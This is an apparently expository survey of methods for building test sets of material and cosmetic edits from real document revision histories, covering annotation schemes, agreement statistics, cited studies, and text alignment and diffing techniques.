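# Building Test Sets of Meaning-Changing and Cosmetic Edits from Real Document Revision Histories

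## What a test set of real edits measures

Here, a detector is a program or model that compares two texts and classifies them as the same or different in meaning. The first text is usually a governing specification, the document that sets what an AI model's output should contain or how the model should behave. The second might be a later version of that document or something a language model drafted from it. A good detector flags the second text when its meaning departs from that of the first, but not when only the wording differs.

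Testing whether a detector can do this requires pairs of texts for which people already know the right answer. Editors of standards, laws, company policies, encyclopedias and software produce candidate pairs whenever they save a change, which leaves an old version and a new one. Some changes are material edits, which alter what the text asserts, requires, permits or does, and others are cosmetic edits, which alter its wording, layout or structure without changing its meaning.

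Take an invented paragraph from a technical standard:

> A client MUST verify the server's certificate before it sends any data. If verification fails, the client MUST log the error and MUST close the connection.

An editor changes the first MUST to SHOULD. In internet standards MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD lets an implementer depart from the rule for a good reason, so a company whose software sometimes skips the check may now be able to claim compliance. That is a material edit, and it touches one word in twenty-six. Another editor leaves the MUSTs alone and rewrites the paragraph:

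> The client MUST NOT send any data until it has verified the server's certificate. If verification fails, it MUST log the error and close the connection.

This edit is cosmetic because it changes the wording of both sentences but not the obligations. A detector that only counted changed words would label this edit meaning-changing and the other one cosmetic.

If the detector lets the SHOULD through, it has missed a material change. If it flags the rewrite, it has raised a false alarm. Each error needs its own rate:

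- miss rate = material edits the detector fails to flag ÷ all material edits
- false-alarm rate = cosmetic edits the detector flags ÷ all cosmetic edits

A test set has to measure both missed changes and false alarms, because a detector can avoid all misses by flagging every edit, or all false alarms by flagging none. Many detectors return a similarity score, say from 0 to 100, and the user picks a cut-off below which a pair counts as different. Raising the cut-off catches more changes like MUST to SHOULD, but it also flags more harmless rewrites. A test set that contained only meaning-changing edits could not distinguish an accurate detector from one that flags too many harmless edits.

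(The example is easy on purpose. Plenty of real edits sit awkwardly between the classes, and researchers have drawn up whole taxonomies of edit intention, the editor's purpose in making a change, partly to cope with them.)

### Constructed edits and natural edits

A researcher can get such pairs from constructed edits, which a researcher or program makes to test a detector, or from natural edits, which people made during ordinary work on a document.

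Constructed edits are useful because their labels follow from how they were made. If a program inserts "not" into a sentence, the meaning has changed, and nobody has to read the sentence to label the edit. Natural edits have the form and frequency of the changes people really make, a mix of typos, reorganisations and quiet reversals of policy, but they don't come with trustworthy labels.

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) shows what the constructed approach can do by testing how language models score the similarity of two documents. A program takes a Wikipedia article, picks a sentence near the middle and alters it in one of three ways: it negates the sentence, swaps "and" with "or", or replaces a name, place or date with another of the same type from elsewhere in the article. It then adds up to nine sentences on each side, from either the same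 article or an unrelated one, which gives 100 possible positions for the altered sentence. Three alterations, two kinds of context, 100 positions and seven models make 4,200 settings, and the models scored at least 100 document pairs in each setting.

No collection of natural edits could support that kind of experiment, because the size, place and type of a change tend to vary together in real documents. Aksoy and colleagues can vary one and hold the others fixed, which is how they found that some models penalise a difference more heavily when it comes early in a document. They can also rerun the experiment whenever a new model appears.

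One of the less obvious drawbacks is that the labels are not quite as certain as they look. Swapping "and" for "or" in "the course is open to students and teachers" hardly changes who may enrol, and a replacement name taken from elsewhere in an article may refer to the same person. The software that finds the names also makes mistakes, such as tagging "the Ptolemaic dynasty" as a date in the paper's own worked example. Aksoy and colleagues acknowledge the tagging errors and rely on a large sample to reduce their effect. In the same example, the edits make Cleopatra a descendant of her dynasty's founder, Cleopatra, a change one would not expect from an editor trying to improve the article.

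The lack of cosmetic edits in the design is a bigger gap for anyone choosing a detector. The only pairs with unchanged meaning are documents compared with themselves. The experiment can therefore show how much a model lowers its score for a material change, but not whether it would lower the score just as much for a paraphrase that preserves the meaning.

In the paper's first version, all five models penalised negation least of the three alterations, and unrelated context lowered the similarity scores. For the revision, the team reworked the negation edit to read more naturally and tested seven models. Every model then penalised negation most, and unrelated context raised the scores in almost all settings. GPT-4o was tested both times, so the change of models cannot fully explain the different results. Some of the apparent differences in model behaviour seem to have come from how the team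 made or scored the pairs.

Aksoy and colleagues anticipate the objection that their edits are idealised, and answer that each type has real counterparts with serious consequences: a stray "not" in a diagnosis, an amendment that forbids what a regulation used to permit, and the missing comma that led to a multi-million-dollar settlement in the 2017 case *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy*. These examples show that such changes happen, but not how often they happen or what else the editor was doing to the text at the time, both of which affect how a detector performs in use. The team also lists kinds of change it has not tried, including shifts of quantifier and of time. The three alterations it did try don't include a change from MUST to SHOULD either.

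### The Swiss government pages

How much does realism matter in practice? Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *SwissGov-RSD*, have some evidence, and it looks dramatic.

The Swiss federal government publishes its web pages in several languages. The versions are supposed to match, but translators make mistakes, and sometimes only one version is updated. In one pair, the German text has a paragraph about locating emergency calls that the English text lacks. Wastl and colleagues collected 235 documents that existed in English, German, French and Italian, discarded 11 faulty ones, and compared the English text of the remaining 224 with each of the other three versions. The texts average roughly 400 words, and the longest has more than 2,800.

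Two hired undergraduates in computational linguistics, native or highly proficient speakers of the languages, annotated each language pair. They read both texts and marked every stretch of words that differed in meaning, on a scale from 1 (an unimportant detail differs) to 5 (completely dissimilar, or absent from the other text). Unmarked words counted as 0. For instance, if a French page says a politician has two *enfants* (children) and the English page says two daughters, the difference rates a 3. After a trial round on three documents, with feedback, each student took half of the collection plus 25 documents assigned to both. The guidelines forbade them to ask a language model for suggestions.

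The 25 shared documents show how closely two annotators agree. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation over all the words, multiplied by 100, so 100 means the two annotators ranked the words identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Agreement was 56.14 for German, 43.61 for French and 65.09 for Italian. The German figure was 9.4 before the researchers discarded one student's annotations and had someone else redo them.

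These numbers are modest, though Wastl and colleagues point out that comparable tasks, such as marking errors in translations, produce similar ones. Much of the disagreement was about what to mark. In the shared German documents, one annotator marked 348 stretches of text and the other 139. One tended to mark only the differing word, while the other marked the whole phrase around it. Where their marks overlapped by half or more, their severity ratings correlated at between 76 and 90 depending on the language, so they mostly agreed on how serious a difference was once both had found it. When a test set's gold labels, the reference answers, come from human judgment, a detector that disagrees with them is therefore not always wrong.

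Wastl and colleagues then ran detectors on these documents and on an older synthetic benchmark for the same task. They tried three approaches. The simplest needs no training on labelled examples. An encoder, a model that turns each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context, processes the two texts separately. For each word *a* in one text, the method finds the word *b* in the other with the most similar numbers, and scores the difference as

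difference(*a*) = 1 − max over *b* of cos(*a*, *b*)

where cos, the cosine similarity, is 1 for a perfect match. The second approach prompts a large language model with three worked examples and asks it for a score for every word. The third trains a model on labelled pairs from the synthetic benchmark. A selection of the results, as correlations with the human labels:

| System | Synthetic benchmark (German / French / Italian) | Swiss government pages (German / French / Italian) |
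|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, trained | 81.6 / 79.9 / 78.2 | 3.9 / 1.1 / 5.3 |
| ModernBERT encoder, trained on all three pairs | 54.7 / 57.5 / 58.1 | 5.7 / 2.5 / 8.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 43.0 / 40.5 / 42.5 | 4.2 / 1.2 / 5.5 |
| XLM-R + SimCSE encoder, untrained on the task | 44.9 / 45.2 / 44.9 | 19.2 / 10.0 / 23.4 |
| LaBSE encoder, untrained on the task | 40.6 / 42.3 / 45.3 | 20.6 / 8.2 / 25.6 |

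The best system on the synthetic benchmark scores more than 78 points lower on the French pages, barely above chance. The language models that Wastl and colleagues ran on the Swiss pages date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The change in ranking should worry a builder of test sets, because anyone who had chosen a detector by its synthetic score would have picked one of the worst for the real documents.

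### Is naturalness to blame?

Wastl and colleagues conclude that models tuned or evaluated only on synthetically augmented data do not generalise well to real-world text. The results fit that conclusion, but they do not isolate naturalness as the cause, and there are several other possible causes.

The trained models learned from the synthetic benchmark's own training portion, so a large part of GPT-4o-mini's 78-point fall may come from having learned patterns specific to that dataset, as the researchers suspect. The encoders without such training are a better gauge of how much harder the Swiss pages are, and their scores fall by about 10 to 36 points, which is still a lot.

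The synthetic benchmark is also only partly artificial. People labelled the differences in its English sentence pairs, then a program joined up to five sentences into a "document", shuffled their order, and machine-translated one side. The resulting documents are much shorter than the Swiss ones. Around 25–30% of their words carry a difference, against 10–17% in the Swiss pages, and Wastl and colleagues say that the two sets differ in domain, length and label distribution as well as in naturalness. Length probably explains part of the lower scores on the Swiss set. The two encoders with the best average scores across the three Swiss language pairs could take in only short inputs, so the researchers had to cut the Swiss documents into pieces for them, which seems to have helped.

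Some of the language models' failures were counting errors. The models had to return exactly one score per word, and the trained GPT-4o-mini returned the wrong number of scores for 7.4% of the Swiss texts, against 0.07% on the synthetic benchmark. The researchers padded or trimmed those answers to fit. A model that returns the wrong number of scores for a thousand-word text may still be able to detect that a paragraph is missing.

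Noisy human labels must lower every system's score, but they don't account for much of the gap between systems and people. On the French pages, the best system scored 12.1, while agreement between two people reached 43.61.

A cleaner test would keep the Swiss pages but replace their natural differences with constructed ones of the same number and size in the same places. If detectors still did much better on the constructed version, naturalness would be the likely reason. Until somebody runs that comparison, the Swiss results support only the narrower claim that a high score on a synthetic benchmark does not guarantee a decent score on real documents.

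The Swiss pages also differ from a revision history because they are versions of a page in different languages, not an old version and its successor. Almost every word differs between languages, so the detector has to work out which passages correspond before it can judge anything. With two successive versions in one language, most of the text is usually identical, and an ordinary comparison program can quickly find the changed words. The hard part is judging what the change did. A detector might do badly at the Swiss task and well at this one, or the reverse. The Swiss study is therefore a reason to test on natural edits, but it cannot replace that test.

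### Where mined revisions come from

Researchers first mined revision histories for training data, before the detectors existed. In *Mining Wikipedia's Article Revision History for Training Computational Linguistics Algorithms*, Nelken and Yamangil (2008) compared adjacent versions of English Wikipedia articles and collected the changes, partly to teach a program to shorten sentences without losing the main point. They extracted more than 380,000 pairs of long and short sentences from the histories of 250,000 articles, while the standard collection for that task held 1,067.

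To use the pairs, Nelken and Yamangil had to assume that an editor who shortens a sentence keeps its core meaning, an assumption they called "patently naïve". Editors also reverse meanings, drop essential facts and fight one another. In their example, deleting the adverb from "Hillary barely won the primaries" still leaves a win, but deleting it from "Hillary almost won the primaries" turns a loss into a win. A program that counts words can't distinguish the two deletions. Nelken and Yamangil left telling such edits apart to future work.

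In *Mining Naturally-occurring Corrections and Paraphrases from Wikipedia's Revision History*, Max and Wisniewski (2010) present WiCoPaCo, a corpus of 408,816 small changes from French Wikipedia. They inspected entries by hand and drew up a typology whose two main branches are meaning-preserving and meaning-altering changes. The first branch includes corrected accents and reworded phrases. The second includes an edit that changes "all" instruction sets to "most" of them, as well as vandalism such as replacing *la paix* (peace) with *l'apéro* (pre-dinner drinks) in a list of noble causes.

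This is very nearly the distinction between cosmetic and material edits, but WiCoPaCo can't serve as a test set as it stands. The typology describes what Max and Wisniewski found on inspection. They did not label the 408,816 entries one by one, and they too left automatic sorting for later. Their extraction rules also exclude edits that a test set needs. They kept only substitutions of at most seven words, so the corpus contains no pure insertions or deletions, such as the addition of a "not". They also discarded changes that left too few words in common, because these might alter the meaning significantly. That rule is sensible for a corpus of paraphrases and spelling corrections, but it removes some of the most interesting cases for testing a detector.

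Turning natural edits into a test set takes considerable work, and the order of the steps matters. The builder first has to define meaning-changing and cosmetic edits, since every later label depends on those definitions, and can then extract the edits and match each old passage to its new version. The first labels come from by-products of editing that are easy to collect, such as commit messages and amendment notes. These weak labels can be wrong, so somebody has to check them against careful human judgment or a decisive test before drawing a sample with enough edits of both kinds. The builder can then check whether the record leaves out certain kinds of edit and whether the models under test saw the revisions during training (contamination). The last step is to test whether a detector that does well on changes people made to documents also does well on texts that language models write.

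## Deciding which edits count as changes of meaning

Researchers have classified revisions since the 1970s, at first to learn how students write and later to study Wikipedia and train writing software. Someone building a test set would want to reuse their categories and labelled edits. Most of the schemes separate edits that change the meaning from edits that don't, but they draw the line in different places. Some of the best-known schemes also record the editor's intention, which is separate from the edit's effect on the text.

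### From student essays to Wikipedia

Much of this work descends from "Analyzing Revision", a 1981 article in which Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte compared the revisions of six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. They called a change that neither adds nor removes information a surface change, and one that adds or deletes content a text-base change. Guislain (1988), in *Revision*, reproduces their chart, which splits each kind in two:

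- Formal changes (surface) cover spelling, tense, number, modality, abbreviation, punctuation and format.
- Meaning-preserving changes (surface) paraphrase the text.
- Microstructure changes (text-base) alter the meaning, but would not affect a summary of the text.
- Macrostructure changes (text-base) would alter the summary.

Additions, deletions and substitutions appear under every heading except formal changes, so the operation alone doesn't reveal the class.

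The chart suits essays better than specifications. Replacing MUST with SHOULD is a change of modality, so an annotator who followed the list strictly would group it with spelling corrections. The summary test is also a poor guide to importance. A summary of a fifty-page standard would probably leave out a single exception, but removing that exception would matter to a company that relied on it. For a detector, microstructure and macrostructure changes are both material.

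Around 2010, researchers turned to Wikipedia and trained programs to separate factual edits from fluency edits. *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia* (Yang, Halfaker and colleagues, 2017) lists Fong and Biuk-Aghai (2010) and Bronner and Monz (2012) as examples of this work. In a 2012 scheme, Johannes Daxenberger and Iryna Gurevych kept the split between surface and text-base changes but based the lower levels on the objects an editor can alter on a Wikipedia page, such as files, templates and references. In *Automatically Classifying Edit Categories in Wikipedia Revisions* (2013), they trained a classifier on a finer set of categories.

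Yang and colleagues objected that such categories miss the reason for an edit. Someone may delete a sentence to simplify a paragraph, for example, or to vandalise it. They worked with Wikipedia editors to define 13 intentions, plus "Other". Four undergraduates then labelled 4,977 randomly chosen revisions with every intention that seemed to apply, and the researchers kept a label if at least three of the four chose it.

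*Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) returns to classifying edits first by whether they change meaning. Its dataset, IteraTeR, includes 4,018 hand-labelled edits from Wikipedia, Wikinews and abstracts of scientific papers. Each edit has one label: Meaning-changed, one of four meaning-preserving intentions (Fluency, Clarity, Coherence and Style), or Other. About 22% are Meaning-changed.

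By 2025 there were so many schemes for classifying edits that Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut (2025), in *UNIT*, merged 24 of them into one. The 24 schemes had 232 categories in all, and they found that categories with similar names can mean different things. "Clarification" in Yang's scheme means explaining an existing fact, for instance with an example, while "Clarity" in IteraTeR means making the text more formal, concise and readable. Only 58.6% of the categories had both a definition and an example.

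Three trained annotators labeling IteraTeR's edits agreed with each other somewhat more when using the merged scheme than when using IteraTeR's own categories. Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.4007 for the merged scheme and 0.3695 for IteraTeR's. The annotators still disagreed a lot, and the trial included no legal or software documents. The merged scheme also has top-level headings for kinds of writing, such as journalism and source code, alongside those for changed and unchanged meaning. Each category is listed under only one heading, so many aren't classified by whether they change meaning.

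*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), the most recent survey, offers a simplified scheme that counts both verification and simplification as meaning-changing. But its definition of simplification includes removing redundancy, and deleting a redundant sentence doesn't change a document's meaning. Converting old labels to this scheme would therefore mislabel some cosmetic deletions as meaning-changing.

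### What the editor meant and what the edit did

A test set for detectors has to label the effect of an edit. A detector has no access to the editor's intention, which is at best a clue to the effect. An editor who tries to clarify a rule may extend it to people it used to exempt, which is a material change. Someone may also try to tighten a rule but only repeat what another paragraph already requires, which leaves the meaning the same.

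IteraTeR's introductory example shows that an edit can change a sentence's meaning even if it was only meant to improve the flow. A scientific abstract first said that an annotation approach "has been applied" for Brazilian Portuguese, and the revised version says it "is currently customized". The edit is labelled Coherence, one of the meaning-preserving classes. The writers may only have wanted the sentence to flow better, but one can apply a method to a language without customising it for that language, so the revised sentence makes a new claim.

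Annotators still need context when they label an edit by its effect. Yang and colleagues labelled whole revisions because some purposes can't be seen in a single edit. When an editor moves a paragraph, for example, one edit deletes it and another inserts it elsewhere, and an annotator who saw only one of these edits would call it material. Each edit can still have its own label, as long as the annotator can see the rest of the revision.

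### Sorting Yang's thirteen categories

The intention labels can still be useful for a first guess at whether an edit changes meaning. The table lists the provisional effect on meaning of each of Yang's categories, with the agreement score (Cronbach's alpha) that Yang and colleagues report.

| Category | Alpha | Provisional effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 0.733 | Material | Adds a fact or assertion |
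| Fact update | 0.744 | Material | Replaces a number, date or status |
| Vandalism | 0.894 | Material | Usually falsifies, deletes or adds content |
| Counter-vandalism | 0.879 | Material | Reverses whatever the vandal did |
| Copy editing | 0.800 | Cosmetic | Rephrases or corrects, though a comma can matter |
| Refactoring | 0.737 | Cosmetic | Moves content, though a rule may land under a heading with a different scope |
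| Wikification | 0.664 | Cosmetic | Adjusts links and formatting |
| Disambiguation | 0.401 | Cosmetic | Points a link to the page the sentence already meant |
| Process | 0.786 | Cosmetic | Adds a maintenance notice and leaves the article's claims alone |
| Clarification | 0.394 | Undecided | An explanation or example can narrow or widen a rule |
| Simplification | 0.528 | Undecided | May remove repetition or may remove a condition |
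| Verification | 0.797 | Undecided | May add a footnote or may delete an unsourced claim |
| Point of view | 0.629 | Undecided | Neutral wording can drop a judgment the text used to make |

Yang and colleagues limit clarification to explanations "without adding new information", so annotators must decide that an edit is cosmetic before they can label it a clarification. Suppose a policy bans "vehicles" from a park and an editor adds "such as cars and motorcycles". A cyclist who was unsure whether the ban applied could now argue that it doesn't.

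Simplification is hard to classify because its definition includes reducing both the complexity and the breadth of a discussion, and allows for the loss of information. A legal sentence is often complicated because it contains exceptions, and an editor may simplify it by leaving one out.

The verification category covers adding or modifying references and removing unverified text. Adding a footnote to a Wikipedia article normally leaves its claims unchanged, while deleting an unsourced sentence removes a claim. In a technical standard, adding a reference can also change the meaning, because citing another document may oblige readers to follow it.

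The four undecided categories together cover at most 8% of the revisions in Yang's random sample, compared with 12% for elaboration, the largest material category, and 5.5% for fact updates. A builder who dropped every undecided edit could therefore lose a good part of the material ones. Undecided edits may well make up a different share of revisions to laws and policies.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

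Cronbach's alpha is a measure of internal consistency, which psychologists commonly use to check whether the questions in a test rise and fall together. Here the four annotators take the place of the questions. For a given category, each annotator's mark on a revision is 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't, and

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the annotators' separate variances ÷ variance of their total)

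where *k* is the number of annotators. If all four mark the same revisions, the totals are mostly 0 or 4 and vary widely, which brings alpha close to 1. If they mark different ones, the totals are mostly 0 or 1, and alpha is low.

The α scores are easier to interpret as agreement between two people. If the four students used a category equally often, the average correlation between pairs of students is α ÷ (4 − 3α). This is about 0.68 for vandalism (α = 0.894), 0.50 for copy editing (0.800), 0.22 for simplification (0.528) and 0.14 for clarification (0.394). Because clarification is rare, a correlation of 0.14 means that when one student chose it, a second student chose it for the same revision only about one time in seven.

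Adding annotators raises alpha even when they agree no better. With twenty students and the same pairwise correlation of 0.14, alpha for clarification would be about 0.77, above the 0.7 that Yang and colleagues cite as acceptable. The overall alpha of 0.782 also doesn't show which categories scored low. Clarification made up only 0.7% of the random sample, or about 35 revisions, so its score is based on few cases.

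Alpha also can't show whether the student annotators were right, or which labels they chose when they disagreed. If they were torn between clarification and copy editing, the disagreement hardly matters for a detector, but a choice between clarification and elaboration determines whether the edit counts as a change of meaning. Agreement on verification is good, at 0.797, but the students were agreeing that an edit dealt with sources, and such an edit may or may not change a claim. Labeling all verification edits as material would therefore produce consistent labels that are often wrong.

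Merging IteraTeR's fine categories into meaning-changing and meaning-preserving edits removes a good deal of the disagreement among its annotators, but probably not all of it. The three annotators lacked a consensus on 312 of the 393 Coherence labels, but in about four-fifths of those disagreements the rival label was Clarity or Fluency, which are also meaning-preserving. They lacked a consensus on 1,023 of the 1,601 Clarity labels, and Coherence and Style account for only about 61% of those disagreements. The rest must involve Fluency, Meaning-changed or Other. Using annotators with more expertise also helps. When linguists relabelled the edits on which no two crowd workers had agreed, kappa rose from 0.3628 to 0.5014.

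### A rule for labelling the effect

A workable rule is to count an edit as material if there is a situation in which a reader following the old text would have to act differently from one following the new text. For texts that describe rather than instruct, an edit is material if there is a situation in which one version would be true and the other false. This rule gives annotators a specific situation to find and argue about, which an impression of "similar meaning" does not. Four invented edits illustrate the rule.

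Suppose an editor changes a building's rule from "Visitors must wear a badge at all times while they are in the building" to "While in the building, visitors must always wear a badge". An annotator can check whether the meaning changed by applying both versions to a visitor who arrives at night, one who stays five minutes and one who never leaves the lobby. Both versions require all three to wear a badge, so the edit is cosmetic, although it rearranges most of the sentence.

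Another editor, with the comment "clarify", changes "Staff must report an accident within 24 hours" to "Staff must report an accident within 24 hours of discovering it". Suppose a forklift damages a shelf on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning. The old rule could be read as setting the deadline at Saturday evening, whereas the new rule sets it at Tuesday morning. If a competent reader could have acted on that reading of the old rule, the edit changes what that reader must do and should be labelled material, even if the editor says the old rule always meant discovery. If the annotators can't agree whether the old rule allowed that reading, the label should be "undecided".

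An edit is material if it changes even one person's duties. In the next example, "All department heads except the head of finance must file a monthly travel report" becomes "All department heads must file a monthly travel report". An editor might well call this a simplification, and no summary of the policy would change. The other department heads have the same duty as before, but the head of finance must now file the report too.

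Suppose an encyclopedia editor cuts "The bridge opened in 1932 and was then the longest in the country" to "The bridge opened in 1932" because the second half has no source. If another bridge was longer in 1932, the old sentence is false and the new one is true, so the edit changes the meaning. If the editor had added a footnote instead, both versions would be true in the same situations, so the edit would be cosmetic.

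An edit should count as a change of meaning only if it changes what the text requires, permits or asserts in a situation within the document's purpose. Without these limits, every edit would count, since even an added comma would matter to someone counting commas. Annotators should also read the passage with the rest of the document, because a definition in another section may cancel an apparent difference or create one that the passage alone doesn't show.

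Under this rule, a single good example proves that an edit is material, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is cosmetic, because the annotator may have lacked imagination or knowledge of the field. Before the cosmetic label becomes final, it helps to work through a fixed list (who must act, on what condition, by when, how much, with what exceptions) and to have a second person look for an example.

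### Two classes, three classes or a scale

Labeling every edit as either meaning-changing or cosmetic makes it simple to calculate a detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate, but it forces annotators to guess on the hard cases. Suppose careful people split evenly on 8% of the edits in a test set, and the builder labels each of those by a coin toss. A detector that is right about everything else will still disagree with about half of those labels. Its measured error rate will be around 4%, which may exceed the real difference between two good detectors.

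A third class, "undecided", keeps those guesses out of the score. But annotators can also use it to avoid hard decisions, and discarding too many hard edits makes the test easy. The remedy is to publish the size of the class and score the detector with and without it. Suppose a test set has 50 material edits, 40 cosmetic and 10 undecided, and a detector flags 45 of the material edits, 4 of the cosmetic and 6 of the undecided. Its miss rate is 10% without the undecided edits and 15% if they all count as material. Its false-alarm rate is 10% without them and 20% if they all count as cosmetic. If two detectors differ by less than those ranges, the undecided edits could reverse their ranking.

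A graded scale, like the 1-to-5 scale Wastl and colleagues used for the Swiss government pages, keeps distinctions that are lost with only two classes. Dropping a safety requirement and changing an office's closing time by five minutes are both material, but few users would want a detector to treat them alike. However, annotators may give a low score because a change is small, because it affects few people or because they aren't sure about it. The travel report might get a 1 for all three reasons. Users who need a yes or no must also pick a cut-off, without a rule for choosing it.

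For most purposes, it is probably best to label each edit as material, cosmetic or undecided, and to score severity separately for material edits only. The annotator then decides whether the meaning changed before considering how much the change matters.

### When an edit fits several classes

A single edit can improve a sentence's grammar, shorten it and change a deadline. Yang and colleagues allow several labels per edit, while Du and colleagues assume one. *ScholaWrite* (2025), a dataset of scholarly writing with 15 intentions, also ties each edit to one primary intention. This is reasonable for studying how people write but risky for testing detectors, because if the editor mainly wanted to improve the grammar, the label won't record the changed deadline.

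In a test set, an edit should count as material if any part of it changes the meaning. If no part clearly does but some part is undecided, the whole edit is undecided. It is cosmetic only if every part is cosmetic. This follows from the rule about situations, because fixing commas in the same edit doesn't undo a changed deadline.

Converting each annotator's labels to material, cosmetic or undecided before counting votes preserves agreement that an edit changed the meaning, even when annotators chose different categories. Suppose two annotators call an edit Elaboration and two call it Fact update. Yang's procedure requires three votes out of four, so the edit gets neither label, although all four annotators chose a category that means the text now contains something new. Du and colleagues released all three annotators' labels for each edit, so a builder can redo the count for IteraTeR.

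Dominance is safe only for single edits. Yang's labels apply to whole revisions, and a revision may be a tangled edit, a saved change that mixes material and cosmetic edits. If each edit independently had a 10% chance of being material, a revision of ten edits would have a 65% chance of containing at least one material edit. Labelling whole revisions by dominance would then make material changes look more than six times as common as they are. It would also credit a detector for flagging a revision even if the detector had responded only to comma changes.

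## Extracting and aligning edits from version histories

A version history rarely stores single edits. It stores successive copies of a text, and the builder has to work out the edits by comparing one copy with the next. The work usually goes through these steps:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Collect versions | A document's history | The plain text of each version, in order |
| Segment | The text of one version | A list of units, such as sentences or numbered provisions |
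| Align | The lists from two versions | Matched units, and units without a match |
| Compute differences | Two matched units | The words that differ |
| Group | Separate differences | Edits, each one coherent change |
| Remove duplicates | All the edits | Distinct edits, with a count for each |
| Split | Distinct edits and their documents | A development set and a test set with no document in common |

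Lan and colleagues warn in their survey that mistakes in one step carry into later ones. If the alignment step fails to match a reworded rule with its old version, annotators see a deletion and an addition, and they will probably label both as material.

### Collecting and matching the text

Jiang, Xu and Stevens (2022) describe a complete pipeline, which they used to build arXivEdits, a corpus of revisions to scientific papers. They sampled 1,000 papers with more than one version from the preprint server arXiv and kept 751 of them, in 1,790 versions. (Their filters removed papers heavy in mathematics, among others, and edits lost to filters are a problem in their own right.)

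They compared each version with the next. Tan and Lee (2014), in *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing*, had compared only the first version with the last. Comparing only those two versions is less work, but it misses any edit that an author later undid and merges two successive edits to a sentence into one.

Both teams took the text from the papers' LaTeX source files. PDFs are riskier. *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS* (2026) points out that extraction can break up equations, Greek letters and superscripts. If a symbol breaks up in one version but not the other, the comparison shows an edit that nobody made.

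Extraction can also hide real edits. Jiang and colleagues replaced every formula with a placeholder to make the sentences easier to read. If an author corrects "less than" to "at most" inside a formula, the old and new sentences look identical. That would be a serious loss in a technical standard, where a formula may set a limit that everyone must meet.

Yina, An and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Element-Aware Cross-Version Differencing of Scientific Documents*, keep such material. Their system divides each version into text, tables, formulas and figures, matches these elements by position, content and structure, then compares each pair with a method suited to its type. On PDFs from journal proofreading, it detected changes with F1 scores of 0.903 for text, 0.855 for tables, 0.862 for formulas and 0.845 for figures. These scores measure only how well the system finds changes. F1 combines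 precision, the share of reported items that are right, with recall, the share of true items found, as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Alignment normally starts with large units so that the program doesn't have to compare every sentence with every other. Tan and Lee matched sections by title before they matched sentences. Jiang and colleagues matched paragraphs by the words they share. Two paragraphs at roughly the same relative position in the paper needed a similarity above 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, while paragraphs further apart needed more than 0.85. A paragraph that an author both moved and rewrote could easily go unmatched. In a pilot on 18 pairs of versions, paragraph matching kept 92.1% of the changed sentence pairs that belonged together.

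A trained model then matched the sentences from old to new and from new to old, and kept only the matches it found in both directions. Its precision was 96.9% and its recall 91.0%. The corpus contains 17,755 sentences that authors reworded, according to the human alignment. At 91.0% recall, the model would miss about 1,600 of them, and each miss would produce a false deletion and a false insertion.

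### Computing the differences

Most comparison programs look for the longest common subsequence of two texts, the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. They report everything else as deleted or inserted. Suppose an office has this notice at its entrance:

> Visitors must sign in. The office closes at six on weekdays.

Someone revises it:

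> The office closes at six on weekdays. Visitors are required to sign in.

An alignment is a path through a grid with the 11 old words along the top and the 13 new words down the side. A step to the right deletes an old word, a step down inserts a new one, and a diagonal step keeps a matching word. The best path from the top left corner to the bottom right has the fewest deletions and insertions. In 1986, Eugene Myers published a fast way to find it, and the GNU diffutils comparison programs use his method, according to *Fine-grained Change Detection in Structured Text* (2017).

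Here the longest common subsequence is the seven-word sentence about the office. Because the sentences have swapped places, no route can keep words from both, and keeping "Visitors", "sign" and "in" would save only three. The shortest set of changes therefore has

11 + 13 − 2 × 7 = 10

steps. The program deletes the four words "Visitors must sign in" at the start and inserts the six words "Visitors are required to sign in" at the end, although visitors have the same duty as before.

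Jiang and colleagues' pipeline handles the move and the paraphrase separately. Sentence alignment pairs the two sentences about visitors. Span alignment, which matches words and phrases of similar meaning, then pairs "must" with "are required to". The pipeline treats words without a partner as insertions or deletions, and partners with different wording as substitutions. It would record one substitution and a change of order for the notice.

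On 200 test sentences, span alignment reached an F1 of about 88, against 75 for latexdiff, a program that uses the subsequence method. The comparison somewhat favours span alignment, because annotators produced the reference edits by correcting a span aligner's output, and the models under test had trained on edits of the same kind. Substitutions by latexdiff averaged 4.7 words, about twice the length of those from span alignment, so each edit to be labelled is more likely to contain both a harmless rewording and a changed condition.

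Hermansson and Cross (2016), in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, tackle moved text directly. Their program, DocuToads, fills a grid with numbers. If old word *i* is the same as new word *j*, then

*m*(*i*, *j*) = *m*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1

and otherwise the cell is 0. A passage that moved intact appears as a diagonal run of rising numbers away from its old position, and the program counts it as one move. It ignores runs shorter than five words, because common phrases recur by chance. The sentence about visitors would escape it, since the longest run its two versions share is "sign in".

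Hermansson and Cross tested DocuToads on three versions each of 20 European Union laws, for which other researchers had counted the substantive amendments by hand. The program's totals accounted for 84% of the variation in the hand counts between pairs of versions, compared with 73% for a standard algorithm that can't recognise moves. For single articles, the figures were 76% and 70%. This is good evidence that DocuToads measures how much a law changed, but weaker evidence that it finds each edit correctly, because errors can cancel out in a total, perhaps more easily over a whole law than within one article.

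Hermansson and Cross also caution that the shortest set of changes may not match what the editor did. This hardly matters for a test set, because the labels record how the edits affect meaning.

### From differences to a test set

One edit may produce several differences between versions. When "A guest must show his pass" becomes "Guests must show their passes", a program may report four or five differences, none of which makes sense alone. Lan and colleagues define an edit as a change that leaves a well-formed text both before and after it. This suggests applying each difference by itself and joining it to its neighbours if the result isn't a proper sentence. People sometimes have equally good reasons for dividing a revision differently, and Jiang and colleagues accepted more than one answer for 16% of the sentence pairs in their development and test sets.

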